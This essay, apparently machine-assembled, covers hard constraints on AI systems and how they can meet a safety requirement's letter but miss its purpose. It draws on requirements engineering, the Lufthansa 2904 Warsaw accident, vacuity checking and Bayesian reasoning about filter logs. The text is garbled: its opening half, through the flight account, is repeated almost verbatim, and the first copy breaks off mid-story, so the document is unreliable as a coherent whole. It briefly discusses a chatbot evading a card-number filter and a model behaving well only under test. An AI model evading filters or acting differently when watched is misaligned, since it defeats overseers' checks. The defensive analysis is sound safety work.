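# When hard constraints on an AI system meet a safety requirement's letter but not its purpose

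## Requirements, their purposes and the constraints that enforce them

A hard constraint on an AI system is a mechanism outside the model's learned behaviour that makes a chosen condition hold whatever the model does. Examples include a filter that withholds any chatbot reply containing a payment card number and a speed limiter on a delivery robot. Engineers like hard constraints because they can guarantee the condition without having to predict how the model will behave on untested inputs.

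But people rarely care about the condition itself. They write a safety requirement to prevent some harm in the world, and preventing that harm is the requirement's *purpose*. A mechanism can test only what it has access to, such as the characters in a reply or the speed of a wheel, so engineers choose a checkable condition, the *stated property*, to stand in for the purpose. The stated property shows that the purpose is met only when combined with at least one further fact about the world, called a *bridging assumption*.

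The card filter's purpose is to stop thieves from spending customers' money. The stated property is that no reply contains sixteen digits in a row, and the bridging assumption is that a card number would leave the system in that form. If a thief gets the chatbot to write the number out in words, the filter has worked correctly and the stated property holds, but the customer still loses the money.

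### Four kinds of hard constraint

The card filter is an *output filter*, which blocks or replaces text, images or labels before a user sees them. *Constrained decoding* acts earlier, while a language model is still writing. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Constrained decoding gives probability zero to every token that would break a fixed grammar or form. A travel assistant that fills in a booking form this way cannot write "some time next week" in the date field.

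Other constraints apply to systems that act. An *action allowlist* is a list of the only actions or tools a software agent may use. It usually comes with a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. If an office assistant's allowlist includes reading mail and saving drafts but not sending mail, the assistant cannot send a message, even if an email instructs it to. A *bounded controller* limits physical motion. For example, a delivery robot's motor controller can cap its speed at walking pace, whatever speed the navigation software requests.

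Developers also train models to avoid the same harms, by rewarding refusals or showing examples of good conduct. Training changes the model's *policy*, the learned rule by which it chooses outputs or actions, and makes a violation less likely but not impossible. A language model normally gives each token a probability proportional to the exponential of a score, and an exponential is never zero, so ordinary training can lower a forbidden token's probability but not reduce it to zero. Even if only one reply in a million is bad, a service that sends ten million replies a day will send about ten bad ones a day on average. In *A reference model for requirements engineering*, lecture slides for a software course, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) point out that once a system contains a learned component, even the description of what the machine does becomes informal.

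A hard constraint makes it possible again to say something definite about one property of the system. That property is *true by construction*, meaning that the way the system is built guarantees it whatever the model inside does, provided that the constraint's mechanism has no faults and cannot be bypassed.

### From the machine's boundary to the world

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is for, has a compact way of describing the gap between a guaranteed property and a prevented harm. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave it its best-known form in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). When it comes to requirements, Zave later wrote of that paper, the environment is not merely the most important thing but the only one. Their scheme has three kinds of statement:

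- R, the requirement, describes what people want to be true in the world.
- S, the specification, describes what the machine must do at its boundary with the world.
- D, the domain assumptions, describes what is true of the world whether or not anyone builds the machine.

The engineers have done their work when they can prove

S, D ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from S and D taken together. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes the paper's full list of five conditions, in which domain knowledge has the letter K. Two of the five call for proofs, one that the requirement follows and one that S and K are consistent. Two others call only for informal checks: the customer has to accept R as expressing everything wanted, and somebody has to confirm that K is true of the environment. No proof can replace those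 two checks, because a proof starts from K and ends at R.

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, had worked the scheme through on a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The requirement is that nobody enters without paying, or more exactly that the number of entries never exceeds the number of coins. The controlling computer has no signal for an entry. It receives a signal when someone inserts a coin and another when someone pushes the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. Two facts about the apparatus fill the gap. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so entries can never outnumber pushes. And nobody can push the barrier while it is locked. The specification therefore tells the computer to lock the barrier whenever pushes have caught up with coins, which gives

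entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins.

The mechanics of the barrier alone ensure the left-hand inequality, while the software ensures the right-hand one with help from the lock. The timing also depends on the apparatus, because hydraulic damping leaves at least 760 milliseconds between pushes, and a lock signal within that time is soon enough.

A requirement cannot always be written straight into the machine. Jackson and Zave give three conditions that a statement must meet before a machine can implement it. It may mention only events that the machine shares with its surroundings, it may constrain only events that the machine controls, and it may not depend on the future. "Nobody enters without paying" fails the first condition because the machine does not share the event of entering. "No customer loses money to a thief" fails the same condition, and more badly.

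However strong its guarantee, a hard constraint secures only S, not D. Godfrey and colleagues move the turnstile to a city park, where D must include, among other things, a fence too tall to jump and too deep to burrow under, a coin slot that never fills up, and a power supply that never fails. If visitors can climb the fence, they can get in without paying even when the software works perfectly.

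*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004), a draft textbook chapter, lists four things engineers have to check: that the program meets its specification, that the specification and the domain assumptions together yield the requirement, that they have found all the relevant requirements, and that they have found all the relevant facts about the domain. The first check can be wholly objective, and a computer can often carry it out. Easterbrook regards the last two as inherently subjective, since people may disagree about what is true of the world and what they need. A hard constraint settles the first check better than testing could, but engineers still have to do the other three.

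### Three places where the purpose can be lost

*The domain assumptions may be false.* Easterbrook's example is a door that unlocks for anyone with a valid password, in a building that only authorised staff should enter. The software can work exactly as specified and still let in other people if staff give them their passwords. Whether D holds also depends on where the system runs. The same lock might work well in an office but fail in a care home whose residents share passwords because they cannot remember them. Better software testing would not prevent either failure. *tl;dr* (2024), a paper on AI and software engineering, makes the same point about control software and collisions.

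Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, found the same kind of gap in a simulated car. The car combines a learned pedestrian detector with a deterministic controller, which brakes when the detector reports a pedestrian within a set distance. The requirement is that the car avoids collisions with pedestrians. The researchers varied the weather and the pedestrians' size, clothing and direction of crossing, and found scenarios in which the car did not brake properly. These included child pedestrians, who look small to the camera, and people crossing from left to right. If the braking rule is the hard constraint, "the detector reports every pedestrian" is a bridging assumption, and it is false for some children. The researchers treated extreme fog differently, as a sign that they had defined the system's operating conditions too broadly. Excluding such fog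 preserves S, D ⊢ R by narrowing D, but it protects pedestrians only if the car stays off the road in those conditions.

*The written requirement may misstate the purpose.* S and D can then both be correct and the proof valid, but the proof shows that the system meets the wrong requirement. Van Lamsweerde's running example in *From Worlds to Machines* is a handbrake controller that must release the handbrake if the engine speed rises. The controller's purpose is to spare drivers from releasing the brake by hand when they want to set off. But engine speed also rises when the air conditioner starts, so a controller that releases the handbrake when someone parked on a slope turns on the air conditioner meets the requirement as written.

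*The specification may hold vacuously*, meaning that it holds only because the situation it covers never arises. A turnstile that stays locked forever never lets in anyone who has not paid. Jackson and Zave rule this out with a second requirement, that the machine must not keep out anyone who has paid.

When the proof of S, D ⊢ R fails, the slides by Godfrey and colleagues list three repairs: strengthen the specification S, strengthen the domain assumptions D, or weaken the requirement R. In their example, a traffic light never shows green in two crossing directions at once, but this prevents collisions only if drivers obey the light and their cars work. Steel walls that rise out of the road at every red light would remove most of the need for those assumptions, but the walls need electricity, so the engineer would still have to assume a working power supply. Strengthening S also costs money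 and makes the system less convenient, whereas strengthening D only requires writing down another assumption, so it is tempting even when that assumption is doubtful.

### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and struck an embankment. A pilot and a passenger died, out of seventy people on board. The accident became a standard teaching case in requirements engineering because a safety interlock had kept part of the braking equipment from operating while the aircraft was already on the runway.

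The interlock controlled two devices. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. Thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forward. Both are valuable on a runway but very dangerous in the air. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives the exact conditions. Once the crew had selected them, the spoilers extended only if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers deployed only if both shock absorbers were compressed. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, which also depended on the wheels turning.

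These conditions are S in the scheme. In Easterbrook's version, the requirement R is that reverse thrust should be available when the aircraft is moving on the runway and unavailable at all other times. The assumption D, which connects S to R, is that an aircraft moving on the runway has its weight on both main gears and an aircraft in the air does not. For the spoilers, fast-turning wheels on both sides could meet the condition instead of weight.

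At Warsaw, D failed for nine seconds. Other aircraft had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind along the approach, so the crew had added about 20 knots to the approach speed, as the airline's manual allowed. They also banked right against a crosswind. By then the wind had become a strong tailwind, about 18 knots at touchdown, against an operating limit of 10. The right gear touched down 770 metres past the runway threshold. The aircraft was so fast that its wings still carried much of its weight, and the sensors did not register the left gear as down until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. In the meantime the pilot had tried the wheel brakes without effect and the crew had set the reversers to full. The wheel-speed alternative for the spoilers did not help because it also required both sides.

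The spoilers and reversers were released as soon as the left shock absorber compressed. The wheel brakes followed about four seconds later.

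## Requirements, their purposes and the constraints that enforce them

A hard constraint on an AI system is a mechanism outside the model's learned behaviour that makes a chosen condition hold whatever the model does. Examples include a filter that withholds any chatbot reply containing a payment card number and a speed limiter on a delivery robot. Engineers like hard constraints because they can rely on the condition holding without predicting how the model will behave on untested inputs.

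People write a safety requirement to prevent some harm, and preventing that harm is the requirement's *purpose*. A mechanism can test only what it can detect, such as the characters in a reply or the speed of a wheel, so engineers choose a checkable condition, the *stated property*, to stand in for the purpose. Meeting the stated property achieves the purpose only if at least one further claim about the world is true. Such a claim is called a *bridging assumption*.

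The card filter's purpose is to stop thieves from spending customers' money. The stated property is that no reply contains sixteen digits in a row, and the bridging assumption is that a card number would leave the system in that form. If a thief gets the chatbot to write the number in words, the filter has worked correctly and the system has met the letter of the requirement, but the customer still loses the money.

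### Four kinds of hard constraint

The card filter is an *output filter*, which blocks or replaces text, images or labels before a user sees them. *Constrained decoding* acts earlier, while a language model is still writing. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Constrained decoding gives probability zero to every token that would break a fixed grammar or format. A travel assistant that fills in a booking form this way cannot write "some time next week" in the date field.

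Other constraints apply to systems that act. An *action allowlist* specifies the only actions or tools that a software agent may use. It usually comes with a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. If an office assistant's allowlist includes reading mail and saving drafts but not sending, the assistant cannot send a message, even if an email instructs it to. A *bounded controller* limits physical motion. For example, a delivery robot's motor controller can cap its speed at walking pace, whatever speed the navigation software requests.

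Developers also train models to avoid the same harms, by rewarding refusals or showing examples of good conduct. Training changes the model's *policy*, the learned rule it uses to choose outputs or actions, and makes a violation less likely but not impossible. A language model normally gives each token a probability proportional to the exponential of a score, and an exponential is never zero, so ordinary training can lower a forbidden token's probability but not to zero. If one reply in a million is bad, a service that sends ten million replies a day will send about ten bad ones a day on average. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) point out in their lecture slides for a software course, *A reference model for requirements engineering*, that once a system contains a learned component, even the specification of the machine becomes informal.

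With a hard constraint, we can again make a definite statement about one property of the system. That property is *true by construction*, meaning that the system's design guarantees it whatever the model does, provided that the mechanism enforcing the constraint has no faults and cannot be bypassed.

### From the machine's boundary to the world

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is for, has a compact way of describing the gap between a guaranteed property and a prevented harm. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave it its best-known form in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). For requirements, Zave later wrote of that paper, the environment is not the most important thing but the only thing. The requirement, R, describes what people want to be true in the world. The specification, S, describes what the machine must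 do at its boundary with the world. Between them stand the domain assumptions, D, which describe what is true of the world whether or not anyone builds the machine. The engineers have done their work when they can prove

S, D ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from S and D taken together. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes the paper's full list of five conditions, in which domain knowledge has the letter K. Two of the five call for proofs, one that the requirement follows and one that S and K are consistent. Two others call only for informal checks: the customer has to accept R as expressing everything wanted, and somebody has to confirm that K is true of the environment. No proof can replace those checks, because the proof takes K for granted and stops at R.

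Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, had already worked the idea through on a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The requirement is that nobody enters without paying, or more exactly that the number of entries never exceeds the number of coins. The controlling computer has no signal for an entry. It receives a signal when someone inserts a coin and another when someone pushes the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. Two facts about the apparatus fill the gap. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so entries can never outnumber pushes. And nobody can push a locked barrier. The specification therefore has the computer lock the barrier whenever pushes have caught up with coins, which gives

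entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins.

The mechanics of the barrier alone ensure the left-hand inequality, while the software ensures the right-hand one with help from the lock. The timing also depends on the apparatus, because hydraulic damping keeps pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart, so a lock signal within that time is soon enough.

Some requirements cannot be written straight into the machine. Jackson and Zave give three conditions that a statement must meet to count as a specification. It may mention only events that the machine shares with its surroundings, it may constrain only events that the machine controls, and it may not depend on the future. "Nobody enters without paying" fails because the computer does not share the event of entering. "No customer loses money to a thief" fails for the same reason, and theft is even further removed from the events the computer shares.

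A hard constraint secures only the specification, S, and however strong it is, it does nothing to secure the domain assumptions, D. Godfrey and colleagues move the turnstile to a city park and list some of what D must include there: a fence too tall to jump and too deep to burrow under, a coin slot that never fills up, and a power supply that never fails. If visitors can climb the fence, they can get in without paying even when the software works perfectly.

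Easterbrook (2004), in the draft textbook chapter *What are requirements?*, separates four things that engineers have to check: whether the program meets its specification, whether the specification and the domain assumptions together yield the requirement, whether they have found all the relevant requirements, and whether they have found all the relevant facts about the domain. The first check can be wholly objective, and a computer can often do it. Easterbrook regards the last two as inherently subjective, since people may disagree about what is true of the world and what they need. A hard constraint settles the first check better than testing could, but it leaves the other three open.

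### Three places where the purpose can be lost

The domain assumptions may be false. Easterbrook gives the example of a door that unlocks for anyone with a valid password, in a building that only authorised staff should enter. If staff share their passwords, other people can get in even though the software works exactly as specified. Whether the assumptions hold also depends on where the system runs. The same lock might work well in an office but fail in a care home whose residents share passwords because they cannot remember them. Better testing of the software would not help in either place. *tl;dr* (2024), a paper on AI and software engineering, makes the same point about control software and collisions.

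*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of this kind in a simulated car. The car combines a learned pedestrian detector with a deterministic controller, which brakes when the detector reports a pedestrian within a set distance. The researchers varied the weather and the pedestrians' size, clothing and direction of crossing. They found that the car did not brake properly in some scenarios involving children, who look small to the camera, people crossing from left to right, or poor weather. If the braking rule is the hard constraint, then "the detector reports every pedestrian" is a bridging assumption, and it is false for some children. The researchers treated extreme fog differently, as a sign that they had defined the system's operating conditions too broadly. Excluding extreme fog from D keeps the proof valid, but it protects pedestrians only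 if the car really stays off the road in such fog.

The written requirement may also misstate the purpose. S and D can then both be correct and the proof valid, but the proof establishes the wrong requirement. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* uses the running example of a car whose handbrake must release if the engine speed rises. This is meant to save drivers from having to release the brake by hand when they want to set off. But engine speed also rises when the air conditioner starts, so a car parked on a slope would meet the requirement as written if it released its handbrake when someone turned on the air conditioning.

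A specification may also hold vacuously, because the situation it covers never arises. For example, a turnstile that stays locked forever meets the requirement that nobody enters without paying. Jackson and Zave rule this out with a second requirement, that the machine must not keep out anyone who has paid.

When the proof fails, Godfrey and colleagues offer three repairs: strengthen the specification, strengthen the domain assumptions, or weaken the requirement. Their example is a traffic light that never shows green in two crossing directions at once. It prevents collisions only if drivers obey it and their cars work. An engineer could remove most of that assumption with steel walls that rise out of the road at every red light, but would still have to assume that the walls have power. Strengthening the specification this way is expensive and inconvenient. Engineers may be tempted to strengthen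 the domain assumptions instead, even when the new assumption is doubtful, because doing so adds no expense on paper.

### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and struck an embankment. Two of the seventy people on board, a pilot and a passenger, died. The accident became a teaching case in requirements engineering because a safety interlock had kept braking equipment from activating while the aircraft was already rolling along the runway.

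The interlock governed two devices, the ground spoilers and the thrust reversers. Ground spoilers are wing panels that destroy lift so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels, and thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forward. Both are useful on a runway but dangerous in the air. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the exact conditions. Once the crew had selected them, the spoilers would extend only if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers would deploy only if the shock absorbers on both sides were compressed. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, which depended on the wheels turning.

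In the scheme, these conditions are S. In Easterbrook's version, the requirement R is that reverse thrust should be available when the aircraft is moving on the runway and unavailable at all other times. D is the assumption that an aircraft has its weight on both main gears when it is moving on the runway but not when it is in the air.

At Warsaw that assumption was false for nine seconds. Other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, on the approach, so the pilots had added about 20 knots to their speed, as the airline's manual allowed. They also banked to the right to counter a crosswind. By touchdown the wind had become a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the operating limit of 10. The right gear met the runway 770 metres past its threshold. The aircraft was moving so fast that its wings still carried much of its weight, and the sensors did not register the left gear as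 down until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. During those nine seconds the pilot tried the wheel brakes without effect, and the crew set the reversers to full. The spoilers could also be triggered by wheel speed, but that condition too had to be met on both sides.

The interlock released the spoilers and reversers when the left shock absorber compressed, with 1,275 metres of runway remaining. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds later. The tyres slid on a layer of water, and the aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit the embankment 90 metres further on. The Main Commission calculated that, at its average rate of braking, the aircraft would have needed roughly 310 metres more runway to stop. It had covered about 755 metres between the first touch of the right gear and the recorded touch of the left. Comparing these two distances suggests that the delay mattered a great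 deal, but does not prove that earlier spoilers and reversers would have saved the aircraft, because an aircraft partly supported by its wings does not brake like one with its full weight on the wheels.

The interlock behaved exactly as its designers had specified. It also met half of the requirement throughout, since neither device deployed in the air. The other half failed because the aircraft was moving on the runway without weight on both gears. The diagnosis depends on how much of the purpose the engineer had written into R beforehand. If R had been the narrower "never deploy in flight", D would have been true and the requirement fully met, and the loss would be traced to an R that left out the need to stop.

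The commission blamed the crew's decisions first, above all the decision to continue a landing with too much tailwind and too much speed when they could still have abandoned it and tried again. It put the design of the braking interlock second, because it had limited what the crew could do, and noted that they had no way to override it. The commission recommended that the manufacturer study an emergency mode in which the spoilers and reversers would work regardless of the interlock's criteria. Such a mode would add a risk, because a crew able to override the interlock on the ground might also do so by mistake in the air.

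Textbook versions of the case, including those of Easterbrook and of Godfrey and colleagues, simplify the mechanism by making the reversers depend on pulses from turning wheels, which stop turning when the aircraft slides on water. On the real aircraft, the reversers depended on the shock absorbers. The logic of the failure is the same in both versions, but the remedy is different. An engineer who trusted the textbook version might replace the wheel sensor with a weight sensor, and so install the condition that failed at Warsaw.

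### Whether a requirement has a purpose beyond its words

All of this assumes that a requirement has a purpose its wording can miss. A sceptic may object that a requirement is only its text, and that people who appeal to a purpose behind it are adding their own wishes afterwards. On this view, anyone who wanted the requirement to cover more should have written that down.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated a similar question in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars is open to argument, and a judge has to look beyond the words to decide. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of doubtful cases. Fuller replied with the example of a working truck from the Second World War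 that some local patriots want to set on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet few people would think the rule was aimed at it. Fuller argued that readers rely on a rule's purpose even in cases that look plain, but notice this only when an odd case fits the rule's words and not its purpose.

His other example is a rule against sleeping in a railway station. One man, waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, nods off sitting upright. Another has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Only the first man has broken the letter of the rule.

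The sceptic goes further than Hart, who did not hold that rules have no purpose. But the sceptic has a point that a purpose can be defined more and more broadly. Jackson and Zave ask what the zoo's requirement is about. It might be the control of a turnstile, the admission of visitors, the zoo's profits, or the profits of the company that owns it. If it is the company's profits, the developers could just as well recommend selling the land. Jackson and Zave therefore propose deciding at the start, in writing, which events in the world the requirement concerns.

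Before choosing a mechanism to prevent harm, safety engineers usually carry out a hazard analysis, which lists the harmful events that a system could cause. They then derive the safety requirements from that list. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, engineers identify hazardous events and then write a safety goal for each. Where such a record exists, anyone can compare a constraint with the harm it was meant to prevent, and there is little force in the objection that they are reading the purpose they want into it after the event. Engineers can often look up what a constraint is for, whereas Fuller's judge had to infer the purpose of the park rule.

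The purposes of many constraints on AI systems are less well documented. A list of banned words may come from an older product, with no note of why any word is on it. A format rule may have been written to make output easier for a program to read, and only later added to a safety document. Legislators may have agreed on a wording because each side hoped for something different from it. A hazard analysis starts from a description of how people will use the system, which the developer of a general-purpose language model may not have. A ban on naming lethal doses of a medicine could be meant to prevent suicides, poisonings or lawsuits, and answering a pharmacist who is checking a prescription would affect each of those purposes differently. If nobody has recorded which purpose the ban serves, a critic who says it fails to serve its purpose must first argue for what that purpose is.

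## Properties that hold whatever the model does

Even when the purpose of a constraint is documented, a critic may dismiss the property it guarantees as "trivially true". That phrase covers several situations that call for different responses. For example, suppose a learned model sets the flow of an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, and a mechanical limiter keeps the flow at or below 5 millilitres an hour.

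If every bag on the ward has the same strength, and 5 millilitres an hour is a safe dose for every patient, then the limit holds by construction and is useful, because it prevents an overdose whatever policy the model has learned. The critic is right that the model could not have broken the limit, and the hospital fitted the limiter to ensure this.

If a nurse loads a bag of ten times the usual strength, the flow still never exceeds 5 millilitres an hour, but the patient can receive ten times the safe dose. The property holds by construction, but it doesn't protect the patient, because the bridging assumption about the drug's strength is false.

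The pump must also stop within a second whenever its sensor detects air in the line. If the sensor is unplugged, it never detects air, so the pump satisfies this rule however it behaves. The rule is then vacuously true, because in logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false.

A vacuous truth is sometimes harmless. "The filter withholds every reply that contains a card number" is vacuously true of a chatbot that has no access to card numbers, and that lack of access keeps the customers safe. A vacuous truth is a problem when people expect the situation the rule covers to arise and rely on the rule to deal with it, as the hospital does with air in the line.

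### Vacuity and interesting witnesses

Researchers first studied vacuity closely in model checking, where software searches all possible runs of a design for one that violates a stated formula. The engineer can examine any such run as a counterexample, but when the search found none, most tools used to report only success.

Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh, who worked on the problem at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, published the standard account in 2001. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, explain it with the requirement that an acknowledgment must follow every request. As a formula this is

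AG(req ⇒ AF ack)

where AG means "at every point of every run" and AF means "sooner or later, however the run continues". A system that never receives a request satisfies the formula, even if its designers forgot to build the part that sends acknowledgments. The environment alone makes the formula true, so it is true of any system in that environment.

By the 2001 definition, a formula that holds in a system is vacuous if we could replace some part of it with any other formula without changing the result. When that part occurs only once, we only need to try the replacement that makes the formula hardest to satisfy. For AG(req ⇒ AF ack), that means replacing "AF ack" with "false", which gives AG(req ⇒ false), or "no request ever arrives". If the model checker confirms this stronger formula too, the original passed vacuously.

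The IBM researchers reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the specification or the environment. The figure comes from chip projects of the 1990s and can't be used to estimate the rate in AI systems, but it shows that skilled engineers write vacuous requirements often enough to make a routine check worthwhile.

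Their remedy was to make the tool produce evidence for a pass as well as a failure, in the form of an *interesting witness*. Kupferman and Vardi (2003) explain in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* that, for the request formula, this is a run that satisfies the formula and contains a request. An engineer can then watch a request arrive and an acknowledgment follow. Lamport (1995), in *Proving Possibility Properties*, recommends a similar sanity check, which is to prove that it always remains possible for a user to press a given key. This is obvious for a real keyboard, but engineers reason about a mathematical model of it, which may rule out the keypress by mistake.

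Later researchers disagreed about the exact definition of vacuity. Under the 2001 version, adding an irrelevant signal to the model of a system can make a vacuous formula non-vacuous. Gurfinkel and Chechik propose a definition without this defect. Vacuity is generally harder to check under their definition, but for several practically important classes of formula the check reduces to ordinary model checking. The two definitions agree when the part of the formula in question occurs only once, so the disagreement does not affect the request example.

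Commercial tools for chip design now routinely report vacuous passes. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) lists common causes, including mismatched signal names and over-constrained environments, where assumptions about the surroundings exclude the cases that matter. A hard constraint can also cause a vacuous pass. If a software agent's sandbox has no network connection, the rule "the agent encrypts every file it sends" will pass every test because the agent can't send any. The tests are no evidence that the agent will encrypt files if somebody later connects the network. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that surrounds such agents, suggests using vacuity detection to automatically detect whether a check constrained anything, but does not attempt it.

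### Proofs that pass and miss the task

A vacuity check cannot find properties that are true but irrelevant to the requirement's purpose. Recent work on AI-written software gives some idea of how common vacuous and irrelevant properties are. Language models can now write a program together with a *contract* and a proof that the program meets it, which a verifier then checks. The contract has a precondition, which describes the permitted inputs, and a postcondition, which describes what the program guarantees about its output. If the precondition excludes every input, or the postcondition allows every output, any program passes.

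*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 AI-written Rust programs that a verifier had accepted. Only 104 had a contract that was vacuous in this strict sense, and for 17 of those the benchmark's own reference contract was also vacuous. Yet only 42.3% of the accepted programs passed all three of the study's checks, which looked for vacuity, ran test cases and compared each contract with the reference. That figure overstates the problem somewhat, because many contracts failed only because the verifier could not prove them equivalent to the reference. For about 24% of the accepted programs, there was firmer evidence of a problem, either a failed test case or a proof of vacuity.

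One of their examples is a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. The generated contract requires the result to have the right length but does not require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the contract would allow [9]. The contract is not vacuous, because it rules out many wrong answers, but a user who relied on it could still get a list that was never in the collection.

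Vacuous contracts were far more common with Houdini, an older tool that Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) tested in *Spec-Harness*. Houdini generates many candidate clauses from templates and deletes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulate until no input can satisfy them all. Houdini had the highest pass rate in the study, 94.2% on one set of tasks. But in 90.7% of its verified contracts that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input. If a check allows vacuous passes, a procedure that keeps whatever passes will tend to collect them.

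A simple structural test can catch some empty contracts. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) require at least one postcondition to refer to a definition in a separate specification file, but they warn that this does not measure vacuity itself. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, and its postcondition refers to a definition called MaxCorrect. That definition accepts any non-negative number, so a program that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] passes both the verifier and the structural test. Their system enforces the structural test on everything it produces, but on two sets of Rust tasks, 11.48% and 14.82% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

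### What a clean record shows about the model

An operator may be tempted to treat a long record of clean outputs as evidence that a model is safe. When a hard constraint guarantees clean outputs, the record is no such evidence. The argument starts from the premise that the constraint makes the property hold for every policy the model might have. An observer is then certain to see the property hold whether the policy is safe or unsafe. The remaining premise is Bayes' rule, by which an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other:

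odds afterwards = odds before × P(observation | benign) / P(observation | unsafe)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. It is 1/1 for a property that holds under every policy, so the odds do not change.

How much an operator learns about a model depends on which observation they use, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the operator thinks the model is benign with probability 0.9. A benign model never attempts the violation, an unsafe one attempts it independently in 0.5% of runs, and a filter blocks every attempt. After a thousand runs, the operator finds that all the filtered outputs are clean. The filter guarantees this result for both kinds of model, so the probability that the model is benign is still 0.9.

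The operator then opens the filter's log and finds that the filter blocked nothing in those thousand runs. A benign model was certain to leave the log empty, while an unsafe model had a probability of 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0067, of doing so. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 150, the odds rise to about 1,350 to 1, and the probability that the model is benign rises to about 0.999.

A leaky filter would let an operator learn a little about the model from the outputs themselves, though less as the filter improved. If it missed one attempt in a hundred, a thousand clean outputs would raise the probability from 0.9 to about 0.904.

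The 0.999 figure depends heavily on the assumed rate of attempts. If an unsafe model makes an attempt only once in 100,000 runs, a thousand runs with an empty log raise the probability only to about 0.901. An empty log is also weak evidence if the model might behave well during tests and badly afterwards. The log contains only attempts that the filter can detect, so a chatbot that writes card numbers out in words also leaves it empty.

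A benign model is also unlikely to have an empty log in practice. Suppose it triggers the filter by accident once in 10,000 runs, while the unsafe model still triggers it in 0.5% of runs. One blocked output in a thousand runs is then more typical of the benign model, and raises the probability that the model is benign to about 0.96. Two blocked outputs lower it to about 0.33. An operator therefore needs the number of blocked outputs and an estimate of the false-alarm rate, and should also read the blocked outputs, since a harmless sixteen-digit order number is easy to tell from a stolen card number.

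Defenders of hard constraints can reply that they installed the filter to limit harm, not to measure the model. This reply is sufficient when the stated property and true bridging assumptions secure the purpose by themselves. If all the bags have the right strength, then to prevent overdoses the ward does not need to know whether the pump's model would have chosen a lethal flow, because the limiter protects the patients either way.

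The reply is not enough when someone uses the clean record to justify a decision that the constraint doesn't cover. An operator might cite a year of clean outputs as a reason to remove the filter or to let the chatbot issue refunds. Both decisions depend on what the model would do without the filter's protection, and the outputs are no evidence of that. The reply is also not enough when the constraint blocks only some routes to the harm, because the model's own tendencies then determine how often the harm happens through the other routes.

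An empty log is also weak evidence that the filter works, because a broken filter and a working one produce the same record if the model never attempts a violation. Engineers can find out which they have by giving the filter forbidden outputs they wrote themselves and checking that it blocks them. This test is the filter's counterpart to an interesting witness, because it creates the situation the rule was written for.

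### Safety properties and the system that does nothing

Many of the properties that hard constraints guarantee are *safety properties* in a technical sense narrower than the everyday one. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguished safety properties, which hold if something never happens, from *liveness properties*, which hold if something eventually happens. The usual summaries are "nothing bad happens" and "something good eventually happens."

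Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined the distinction formally in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. For example, if two trains must never be on the same stretch of single track at the same time, nothing that happens after they are can undo the violation. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into a run that satisfies it, so an observer who has seen only the beginning of a run can never be sure that the property has failed. They proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

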